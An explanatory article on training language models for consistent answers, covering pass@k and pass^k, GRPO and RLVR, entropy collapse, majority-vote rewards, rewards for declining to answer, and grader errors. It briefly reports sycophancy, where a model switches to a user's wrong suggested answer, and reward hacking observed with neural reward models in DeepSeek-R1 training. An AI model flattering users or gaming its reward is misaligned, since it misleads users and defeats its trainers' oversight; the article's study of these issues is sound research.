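# Training language models with rewards for consistent answers

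## What consistency is and how reinforcement learning can reward it

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give different answers when asked the same question more than once. Consistency training methods try to reduce this variation. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) define the term broadly, as any training procedure that encourages a model to produce similar outputs across related inputs or repeated samples without requiring a labelled target answer. Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. A reward for agreement is easy to compute because it doesn't require knowing the right answer, but this also means it can reward answers that agree and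 are wrong.

Suppose a user asks a model, "A jacket costs €80 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before?" The answer is €100, since €80 is four fifths of the old price. An easy mistake is to add 20% to €80, which gives €96. If the user sends the question five times, the model might return €100, €100, €96, €100 and €96. This model is inconsistent across repeated samples, which means it gives different answers to the same prompt (the text that the user sends).

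Small changes to the prompt can have the same effect. The model might answer €100 for the wording above and €96 for "With 20% off, a jacket comes to €80; find the full price", or €100 in English and €96 in Turkish. In a multiple-choice version, moving €100 from option A to option C might change the answer. The model might also switch from €100 to €96 if the user adds "I think it's €96". Researchers use the term sycophancy for changing an answer to fit what the user seems to believe or want. The written reasoning can also contradict the final answer, as when a response divides 80 by 0.8, gets 100, and ends with "The answer is €96".

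Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat most of these cases as failures of invariance. If g is a change to the prompt that should not matter, and f(x) is the model's answer to prompt x, an invariant model satisfies f(g(x)) = f(x) for every x. A mismatch between reasoning and answer needs a different test. In one they describe, a researcher changes the factor in the prompt that the written reasoning presents as decisive, then checks whether the answer changes accordingly. They argue for a classification but do not measure error rates, so the paper does not show how common each kind of failure is. Some changes to the prompt should also change the answer. For example, a discount of 25% should change the answer from €100 to about €106.67, so a model that still returned €100 would be wrong even though its answer was stable.

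### Consistency, correctness and reliability

A model's answers are consistent if they agree with one another, whether or not they match the facts. A model that gives the same wrong answer, €96, every time, in every wording and every language, is perfectly consistent. A reliable model is correct on every attempt and under every harmless variation of the question, so it is also consistent. Some researchers define reliability more broadly. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) summarizes a scheme by Rabanser and colleagues that also includes predictability and safety.

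For repeated attempts at a fixed prompt, evaluators use three measures. The accuracy of a single attempt is pass@1. The probability that at least one of k attempts is correct is pass@k, and the probability that all k attempts are correct is pass^k. If the model has probability ρ of answering a particular question correctly, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)^k

pass^k = ρ^k

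A benchmark score is the average of these values over the questions. The powers are taken before averaging, which can give a different result from averaging first. For example, two models can both have a pass@1 of 60% when Model A is right 60% of the time on every question, while Model B is always right on 60% of the questions and never right on the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
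| pass@8 | 0.999 | 0.60 |
| pass^8 | 0.017 | 0.60 |

On any question, Model A fails all eight attempts with probability 0.4^8, or about 0.0007, and succeeds on all eight with probability 0.6^8, or about 0.017. Model B's result on a question is the same on every attempt. Every other model with 60% single-attempt accuracy falls between these two. Because ρ^k is convex in ρ, pass^k for a given average accuracy is lowest when every question has the same ρ and highest when every ρ is 0 or 1. The reverse is true for pass@k.

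Agents with the same average success rate can therefore differ widely in consistency. Milletarì and Kundu give the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. Its pass@1 is 0.35, and its pass^8 is about 0.04, nearly all of it from the easier tasks. An agent with a 35% chance on every task would have the same pass@1 but a pass^8 of about 0.0002.

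The right measure depends on the use. A programmer who can test eight candidate programs needs only one that works, so pass@8 is the relevant measure. A company whose software handles the same refund request thousands of times needs a high pass^k, which it has to estimate from a limited number of runs. Neither measure covers paraphrases or misleading hints unless the evaluator includes them among the attempts. Pass^k also doesn't measure whether a model repeats the same wrong answer. On each question Model B gets wrong, it could give one wrong answer eight times or eight different ones and get the same score.

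### Why an unchanged prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The software then draws a token at random with those probabilities. The sampling temperature, T, controls how evenly the probability is spread across tokens, with lower values concentrating it on the top-scoring ones. At T = 0, by convention, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. The random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, so a run with the same starting seed repeats exactly if everything else stays fixed, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken*.

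Other conditions often do not stay fixed. Computers round the result of each addition to limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into blocks, and the split can depend on the batch size, the number of requests they process together. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests. In September 2025, Horace He argued in *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, that this varying load is the main reason hosted models give varying output even at temperature zero; Willison (2025) quotes the central passage. The company also released replacement routines whose results do not depend on the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built on them in SGLang, a program for serving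 models.

Changing the hardware or batch size can greatly affect a model's measured accuracy, even with greedy decoding. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding under twelve set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. One small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was tested on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers shift the score substantially. On the larger MATH500 test, the same model's standard deviation in bfloat16 was about one point.

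The rounding differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. In one case from the same experiments, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. The two responses diverged from that token on.

Training does not remove this cause of variation, because it changes the model's weights, while the rounding happens in the software and hardware that run the model. A method that widened the gap between the two most likely tokens might make such flips rarer, but only batch-invariant routines or higher precision address the rounding itself. Hydari and Iqbal note that customers of a managed service usually cannot remove this variation by fixing a seed.

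### Policy, rollout, reward and environment

Training can change the probability of each possible response. In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A rollout is one complete response sampled from that distribution, or one full attempt at a task with several steps. The environment consists of the prompts or tasks, the rules for attempting them, and a grader that assigns each rollout a reward. For the jacket question, the environment could be a file of word problems and a short program that compares the last number in a response with the stored answer.

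A common algorithm for the update is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *OR Else* (2026) traces to DeepSeekMath, a project of the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each question, GRPO samples a group of G rollouts, collects their rewards r₁ to r_G, and computes an advantage for each rollout i:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

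Suppose that 4 of 16 rollouts on the jacket question reach €100 and receive a reward of 1, while the other 12 receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If 15 of 16 are correct, each correct rollout has an advantage of only about +0.26, and the wrong one has about −3.87. If the rewards are all 0 or all 1, every advantage is zero (implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero) and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. A model that answers €96 in all 16 rollouts therefore receives no correction from this question, even though the grader has the right answer.

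Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, give the full objective. Write wᵢ for the probability of rollout i under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Training maximizes the average over the group of

min(wᵢAᵢ, clip(wᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β·KL

where clip keeps wᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Clipping removes the incentive to push a rollout's probability much further up or down in a single update. KL is a measure of the distance between the policy and a reference copy of it, and the weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes drifting away from that copy.

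The formula works with any reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program or a reference answer to check whether a response is correct. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented training procedure, introduced the name. The approach it modified uses a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict human preferences. RLVR replaces that model with a verification function, which returns a fixed reward for a verifiably correct response and zero for any other. In *ReSyn* (2026), for instance, each question has its own verifier, which returns 1 or 0.

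DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known case. Guo and colleagues started from a base model and rewarded it for correct final answers to mathematics problems, code that passed test cases and adherence to a prescribed format. They avoided neural reward models for these tasks because they had observed reward hacking, in which the policy earns reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question. The model's pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward does not measure consistency, because the grader compares each rollout only with the known answer and not with other rollouts.

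### Putting agreement into the reward

Pres and colleagues trace the problem to that separate scoring. A sycophantic response can look reasonable by itself, and the fault appears only when it is compared with the response to a neutral version of the prompt. They therefore propose a consistency function φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂), which takes two related prompts and the model's answers to both. In the simplest version, φ is 0 if the answers stand in the required relation and −1 if they do not. Answers to paraphrases should mean the same thing, and answers to a statement and its contradiction should contradict each other.

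φ does not include the correct answer, so a model can easily satisfy it in unwanted ways. A model that replied "I am not sure" to every version of every question would get the maximum score on paraphrases. Pres and colleagues acknowledge such degenerate solutions and recommend combining consistency with an ordinary training objective, for example by maximizing L + λE[φ], where L is the ordinary objective, E[φ] is the average of the consistency function over sampled answers, and λ sets the weight of consistency. They also suggest training for consistency in a separate stage after the main training, with a penalty on drift from the earlier model.

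*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) contains a concrete reward of the combined type, for models whose choice depends on the order of the options. In the version with two orderings, the method pairs each rollout under one ordering with a rollout under the other. Both receive +1 if they choose the same option by content and −1 if they do not. The method multiplies this by λ and adds it to a correctness reward of +1 or −1, along with small terms for length and format. If one leaves the small terms aside, four totals are possible:

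| | Agrees with its partner | Disagrees with its partner |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 + λ | 1 − λ |
| Wrong | −1 + λ | −1 − λ |

Every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one when λ is below 1, but when λ is above 1, a wrong answer that agrees with its partner scores higher than a correct answer that does not. Even when λ is below 1, agreement reduces the penalty for a wrong answer, so choosing λ means deciding how heavily to penalize repeated mistakes.

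### Agreement as a sign of correctness

The case for rewarding agreement with no known answer at all rests on an observation about decoding, the step in which software turns a model's probabilities into text. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, showed models a few worked examples with written reasoning and then sampled 40 responses to each new question, where earlier practice took a single greedy response. They extracted the final answer from each response and returned the most frequent one. If aᵢ is the answer in the i-th of m samples, the method returns

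argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where 1(·) equals 1 when the equation inside holds and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues called the method self-consistency. It involves no training and no known answers, and the reasoning texts play no part in the vote.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%, and that of the much weaker UL2-20B from 4.1% to 7.3%. On a task of joining the last letters of words, UL2-20B scored zero with or without voting, because voting can only help when some of the model's answers are correct.

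Wang and colleagues' explanation is that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer even when they differ, while faulty ones reach various answers. They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the whole response, adjusted for length. With this weighting, PaLM-540B scored 74.1%, no better than with a plain count. The model gave its correct and incorrect responses similar probabilities, so counting votes provided information about correctness that those probabilities did not.

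Whether voting works depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that voting can succeed even when a model is right only 30% of the time, provided that its wrong answers are diverse. On the jacket question, suppose that 30% of samples give €100 and ten wrong answers get 7% each. A large vote returns €100 almost every time. Now suppose that 40% of samples give €96, 30% give €100, and the rest are scattered among other answers. A large vote now almost always returns €96, even though a single sample is still right 30% of the time. The guide also states that accuracy rises steadily with more samples. That may be true on average over a benchmark, but it is false for a question like this one.

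Voting also affects the two models with 60% accuracy differently. A vote over 41 independent samples raises Model A's accuracy to about 90%, even if all its wrong samples on a question give the same answer. Model B's accuracy stays at 60% because it always gets the same 40% of questions wrong.

Voting can still help after RLVR. When Guo and colleagues applied it to DeepSeek-R1-Zero with 16 samples per question, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 77.9% to 86.7%. The trained model's rollouts therefore still gave different answers on some problems where the most frequent answer was right. Voting requires answers that a program can compare. Wang and colleagues limited it to questions with a fixed set of possible answers, and suggested that it could be extended to open-ended writing with a good test of whether two texts agree.

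Taking a majority vote over samples when a model answers a question doesn't change the model. A majority-vote reward uses the same count to train the model, by rewarding every rollout that matches the most frequent answer in its group. If the most frequent answer to a question is €96, with 40% of the samples, this training would make €96 more likely.

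## Rewards for correct answers and their effect on repeatability and variety

Ordinary RLVR does not reward agreement between rollouts, but it still affects consistency. If training raises the probability of €100 on the jacket question from 60% to 95%, the chance that eight attempts all return €100 rises from about 2% to about 66%. The effect on questions the model rarely gets right is harder to predict. Training could make the correct answer common, or it could stop the model from producing an answer it used to find once in a hundred attempts.

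### Single-attempt accuracy and coverage

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR at values of k in the hundreds. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and several sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, with versions that another project had trained using GRPO and a reward for correctness only. Every model received the same kind of prompt, sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and could write up to 16,384 tokens. The researchers made similar comparisons for programming and for mathematics with images.

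The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models (the models before RLVR) overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also trained their own model on 2,000 competition problems. As training went on, its pass@1 on those problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but its pass@256 fell.

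Both results follow from changes in accuracy on individual questions. For Qwen2.5-7B on Minerva, training increased the number of questions with accuracy near 100% and reduced the number with accuracy of 10% or 20%. It also increased the number that the model never solved. Training therefore made the model less like Model A and more like Model B, the two models with 60% accuracy described earlier. Yue and colleagues did not report pass^k, but this shift should raise it, because the trained model answers more questions correctly on nearly every attempt.

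With hundreds of attempts, a model can also reach the right number through faulty reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to GSM8K questions that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so lucky guesses explain little of the coverage there. They also claim that the trained model's reasoning already lay within the base model's range, but the evidence for this is weaker. The base model assigned high probability to the trained model's responses, but they tested this on only two AIME problems.

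Changes to the training procedure did little to improve pass@k. Six algorithms gave similar results, and using 32 rollouts per question instead of 8 improved pass@k only slightly. A KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model, did raise the pass@k curve above that of the base model.

### Later evidence on the limits of RLVR

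One reason to expect limited gains from GRPO on hard questions is that every advantage in a group is zero when none of its rollouts is correct. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model most needs new methods for these questions. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, describes a formal version of the argument, in which no algorithm of this type can make progress if the base model cannot produce any correct answer. However, failure in 256 attempts does not show that a model cannot produce one, since a question with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has about a 77% chance of going unsolved in all 256.

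Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed the problems that a base model had failed 256 times. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems. Some of the unsolved problems became solvable early in training, but more of the solvable ones became unsolvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell. Most of the decline came late: between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, problems with seven or eight correct rollouts out of eight made up 64.3% of the training weight, up from 16.0% at the start.

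In another experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts were wrong. Pass@256 rose above the base model's level on the harder benchmarks. Under GRPO, the model would learn nothing from these problems, but Chen and colleagues' loss function still penalizes the wrong rollouts. The model could therefore improve by making its usual mistakes less likely, without a correct solution to copy.

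Two other experiments showed no crossover. In *AuXSpec* (2026), models wrote formal specifications for programs, and the RL-trained model stayed ahead at every k. At k = 256 it solved 96.3% of the problems, compared with 85.7% for its starting model. The starting model gained 2.7 points from the last doubling of k, so more attempts might have narrowed the gap further. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) used mazes shown as images. On the harder mazes, the base model never succeeded in up to 512 attempts, while the trained model solved about 10% of mazes with two turns.

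The crossover that Yue and colleagues found therefore does not always occur. The review of reward modelling concludes that the outcome depends on how close the base model is to solving the task. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) is more sceptical. It divides the gains into finishing a response, reliability, and reach (solving new problems), and concludes that training rarely extends reach. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise finds that RLVR changes a model's output distribution rather than its internal representations of arithmetic errors. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR adds new abilities, but both sides accept that it makes correct answers more frequent on questions the model could already solve.

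### How entropy collapses

Many researchers track the narrowing of a model's responses through entropy. At one position in a response, the entropy of the next-token distribution is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

and the entropy of the policy is the average over positions and responses. Suppose a model solving the jacket question has written "the old price is 80" and has three ways to continue. It writes "divided by 0.8" with probability 60%, "times 1.25" with probability 10%, and "times 1.2" with probability 30%. The first two give €100 and the last gives €96. Treating each phrase as one token, the entropy is about 0.90. If training moved the probabilities to 98%, 1% and 1%, it would be about 0.11.

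Training can cause this fall even though two of the phrases are correct. Both correct phrases have the same positive advantage, but "divided by 0.8" appears in six times as many rollouts as "times 1.25", so it receives six times as many upward pushes. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, if each phrase's score can change independently, the first expected update raises the probability of "divided by 0.8", lowers that of "times 1.2", and slightly lowers that of "times 1.25". The next batch contains even fewer examples of the rarer correct method. By the time every rollout is correct and the question stops affecting the policy, one method may dominate.

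Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, use an approximate formula for the change in entropy at one position:

ΔH ≈ −η · E[A(1 − p)²(log p + H)]

Here η is the learning rate, p is the probability of the sampled token, A is its advantage, and E is the average over sampled tokens. The last factor is positive for common tokens and negative for rare ones, so rewarding a common token lowers entropy and rewarding a rare one raises it. In the jacket example, the factor is about 0.39 for "divided by 0.8" and −1.40 for "times 1.25". When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, the decreases outweighed the increases. Entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within the first 50 steps and soon came close to zero.

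GRPO's clipping adds to the imbalance. With the usual upper limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio, a token with a 1% probability can rise only to 1.2% before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, but a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) raised the limit to 1.28, and entropy increased during training instead of collapsing. It also found that entropy was lower with smaller and less varied training sets, although a model trained on about 600 problems was roughly as accurate as one trained on 17,000.

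Accuracy can improve without a collapse in entropy. Jin and colleagues added an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended higher than in ordinary training, where it levelled off early. But entropy alone is a poor guide to performance. Its correlation with average accuracy was 0.42 on AIME 2024 and −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Restoring randomness after training also does not fully restore coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model at large k.

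### A reward that is indifferent to variety

The reward itself does nothing to prevent the loss of correct methods. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, state this as a theorem. For a given prompt, let Y⁺ be the set of correct responses and π(y) the probability of response y. Ordinary RLVR maximizes

Z = Σ π(y), summed over all y in Y⁺

which is the total probability of a correct response. The theorem states that every policy with all its probability on Y⁺ is optimal. The proof is short, because Z is then 1 and no probability can exceed 1. A model that always divides by 0.8 and a model that uses each correct method equally often get the same score.

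The training process therefore determines which of these policies the model reaches. Lochab and colleagues show that if one correct response is more probable than another, an update will, on average, widen the ratio between their probabilities. A response can also become too rare to recover. With eight rollouts per question, a method with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of batches, and the other batches do nothing to reinforce it. In a small simulation with three correct outputs, training collapsed onto one of them at random, even when all three started equally likely.

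This mechanism does not by itself explain the loss of pass@k, because pass@k depends on Z and not on how Z is divided among correct responses. A model that always divides by 0.8 and always gets €100 has a pass@k of 1 on the jacket question. Pass@k falls only if something else also happens, such as when a different question needs a method that has become rare. In a related result, Lochab and colleagues prove that if a change in conditions could make a limited number of correct responses unusable, the policy that spreads its probability evenly over all correct responses keeps the most probability on usable ones in the worst case.

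Their method, UCPO, makes this even spread the only optimum. For each prompt it maximizes

log Z − τ·KL(u‖q)

where q is the model's distribution among correct responses, u is the uniform distribution over them, and τ sets the strength of the penalty for unevenness. In practice, UCPO gives correct rollouts the same total advantage as GRPO but divides it differently. Suppose three correct rollouts have relative probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. GRPO gives each a third of the total, while UCPO with τ = 0.5 gives them about 22%, 28% and 50%.

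Lochab and colleagues trained three models with up to 7 billion parameters on about 10,000 competition problems and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. Compared with GRPO, UCPO raised average pass@64 by 3.5, 3.6 and 4.8 points. Average pass@1 was almost unchanged for the two larger models and fell by 2.0 points for the smallest. The largest gain on any one benchmark was about 13 points, or four of 30 problems, for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024.

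### Which questions each objective improves

Repeatability and coverage also require training to concentrate on different questions. Let p be the probability that one attempt at a question is correct. The benefit of a small increase in p is the slope of the objective:

d/dp [p^k] = k·p^(k−1) for pass^k

d/dp [1 − (1 − p)^k] = k·(1 − p)^(k−1) for pass@k

The table gives the slopes for k = 4 and for two other objectives. Only comparisons within a row matter, since the learning rate can scale a whole row up or down.

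| Objective | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass^4 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| pass@1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| pass@4 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| MaxRL, four terms | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

Training for pass^4 gives almost all the weight to nearly solved questions. Raising a question's success rate p from 0.90 to 0.91 adds about 0.03 to pass^4 but almost nothing to pass@4, which gains most from hard questions. Ordinary RLVR maximizes pass@1, so in principle the same increase in p counts equally on every question. GRPO changes this because it divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)) in a large group. The resulting weights are 2.5, 2.0 and 3.3 for p = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, so GRPO gives extra weight to both hard and nearly solved questions.

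Chen and colleagues note that if one correct rollout out of eight means the model's success rate p on a question is 1/8, pass@256 is already so close to 1 that further training on the question cannot raise it noticeably. They conclude that most RLVR updates do not improve coverage. However, one success is weak evidence about p. A question with p = 0.5% produces at least one success in eight rollouts about 4% of the time, and its pass@256 is only about 72%.

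Their own method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), allows for this uncertainty by averaging the slope over the values of p that fit the observed rollouts. For k = 256, the average is about 8.7 after no successes, 0.27 after one, and less than 0.01 after two or more. BBG weights updates by this kind of estimate and skips questions where it is very small. On AIME 2025, BBG raised pass@256 from the base model's 53.3% to 63.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. Pass@1 rose from 7.4% to 9.9% with BBG and to 10.8% with GRPO. BBG also reduces the weight of positive rewards, so the choice of questions was not the only difference from GRPO.

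Lochab and colleagues tested a version of RLVR that optimized pass@k directly. Its average pass@64 was higher than GRPO's by 3.1, 0.2 and 2.8 points on the three models, but its pass@1 was lower by 6.7, 4.7 and 5.3 points. The slopes may explain this, since raising a success rate from 90% to 99% adds little to pass@k. The trade-off would be bad for someone who uses a single answer, and worse for an agent that must succeed every time it repeats a task.

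*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes an objective, MaxRL, that favours hard questions without abandoning the easier ones. It starts from log p, the usual objective when a program can compute the probability of the right answer directly. The slope of log p is 1/p, which equals the sum of the slopes of pass@1, pass@2/2, pass@3/3 and so on. MaxRL keeps the first T terms of this sum, giving a slope of

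(1 − (1 − p)^T) / p

At p = 0.9 this is still slightly more than 1. The change to the training code is small. MaxRL divides each reward's difference from the group average by that average, whereas GRPO divides it by the standard deviation. With 4 correct rollouts out of 16, each correct rollout has an advantage of +3 and each wrong one −1. With 15 correct, the advantages are about +0.07 and −1. A group with no correct rollouts still contributes nothing.

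*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that MaxRL outperformed GRPO across the models and tasks tested, without the usual trade-off between measures. On mathematical reasoning, it used attempts up to 20 times as efficiently as GRPO, provided that a perfect verifier picked out the correct answer. That condition limits the practical value of any gain in pass@k, because a user who cannot tell which of 64 answers is right does not benefit from knowing that one of them is.

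### Varied reasoning and varied answers

A model can vary its reasoning and still be perfectly consistent. Each complete response z contains a final answer y, so the entropy of the responses divides exactly into two parts:

H(z) = H(y) + H(z | y)

H(y) measures the variety of final answers, and H(z | y) measures the average variety of responses that share an answer. A model might always arrive at €100, dividing by 0.8 half the time and multiplying by 1.25 the other half. The entropy of its answers, H(y), is then zero, but H(z | y) is positive because its reasoning varies. Consistency is a property of the answers, so it requires only that H(y) be small.

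UCPO increases variety among correct responses, so it does not conflict with consistency on questions with a single right answer. Lochab and colleagues measured this variety by the share of mathematical expressions in a correct solution that did not appear in other correct solutions to the same problem. The average was 0.215 with UCPO and 0.182 with GRPO. A general entropy bonus, which applies to all responses, lowered it to 0.154. Such a bonus can spread probability over wrong answers or different wordings without adding new methods.

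Repeatability and variety conflict when the model usually gets a question wrong. Suppose it gives the wrong answer, €96, in 95% of attempts and the correct answer, €100, in 5%. At least one of 64 attempts will be correct about 96% of the time, so the variety is useful to anyone who can check the answers. Training the model to always answer €96 reduces that chance to zero, and a majority-vote reward would encourage this. A reward based on the known answer encourages €100 instead, but only when a group of rollouts includes a correct one. About 66% of groups of eight would include none.

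Questions with several good answers create another conflict. Many different programs can pass the same tests, and a request for story ideas has no single right response. A company that wants predictable software may prefer the same program every time, while a writer would want different story ideas. For such questions, variety among correct responses includes different final answers, so rewarding identical answers would directly oppose UCPO.

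### Guessing, declining and stating confidence

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else also encourages guessing. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Under GRPO, declining to answer has a negative advantage whenever another rollout in the group guesses correctly.

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, counted how many factual questions models left unanswered. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, while an RL-trained reasoning model of the same size left only 63. Both were about 17% accurate on questions that all the compared models attempted, so the additional attempts did not reflect better knowledge. RL may not be the main cause of the drop in unanswered questions, because a model of the same size trained only by distillation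 left just 76. DeepSeek-R1 also attempted many more questions than DeepSeek-V3, but it was more accurate on shared questions (34.6% versus 27.5%).

Paying a small amount for declining changes the incentive. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave 1 for a correct short answer, 0.1 for declining, 0 for a wrong answer and −0.2 for a response in the wrong format. With these values, guessing pays only if the chance of being right is above 10%. In general, if declining earns d and a wrong answer costs c, guessing pays when

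p > (d + c) / (1 + c)

A designer who wants the model to decline whenever it is less than 50% sure could set d = 0 and c = 1.

Wang and colleagues trained on ordinary questions and on mathematics problems, a quarter of which had no answer. They also rewarded factual accuracy in long responses, so the results do not isolate the effect of rewarding a model for declining to answer. In one version of the training, the share of unanswerable mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B recognized rose from 5.5% to 78.1%. A model that declined everything would score 100% on that test, but Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the trivia questions of TriviaQA also rose, from 33.7% to 41.2%, while its share of wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 18.8%. On SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions, accuracy fell from 2.7% to 0.7% and wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 5.0%. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by 7.5 points,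 whereas MiMo-7B, another model, improved on the same test.

During MiMo-7B's first 40 training steps on TriviaQA, declining to answer became common and wrong answers fell quickly, but accuracy barely changed. Accuracy rose clearly only later. A model can apparently learn to withhold doubtful answers faster than it can learn to give better ones.

Another approach is to have the model state its confidence. RLCR, the method in the paper *Beyond Binary Rewards*, applies to responses that include a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is now 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

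c − (q − c)²

If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q = p, so the model does best by stating the true probability, which gives an average reward of p². Because p² increases with p, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A wrong answer receives −1 when given with full confidence, but only −0.0025 when given with 5% confidence. RLCR does not stop the model from guessing, but a user or program can ignore answers with low confidence.

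The derivation identifies the best policy, which training may not reach. Ordinary RLVR provides no such incentive. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO raised the probability the model assigned to both its correct and its wrong responses, and narrowed the gap between them. The effect was stronger when entropy collapsed further. In contrast, Tu and colleagues found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller for DeepSeek-R1 (0.32) than for DeepSeek-V3 (0.50), so poorer calibration is not inevitable.

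### When the grader makes mistakes

All these rewards depend on the grader being right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grader errors. Programs that check mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers (false negatives). Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference answer but written differently. Tests for computer programs tend to accept wrong programs (false positives), and language models acting as judges often accept wrong answers too. Accepting a correct answer reached through faulty steps is also a false positive if the designer cares about valid reasoning.

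Let a be the probability that the grader accepts a wrong response and b the probability that it rejects a correct one. If errors are random, the average difference in reward between correct and wrong responses shrinks from 1 to

J = 1 − a − b

Training should then be slower if J is positive, make no progress if J is zero, and favour wrong answers if J is negative. Experimental results broadly match these predictions, with exceptions. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with no rewards reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

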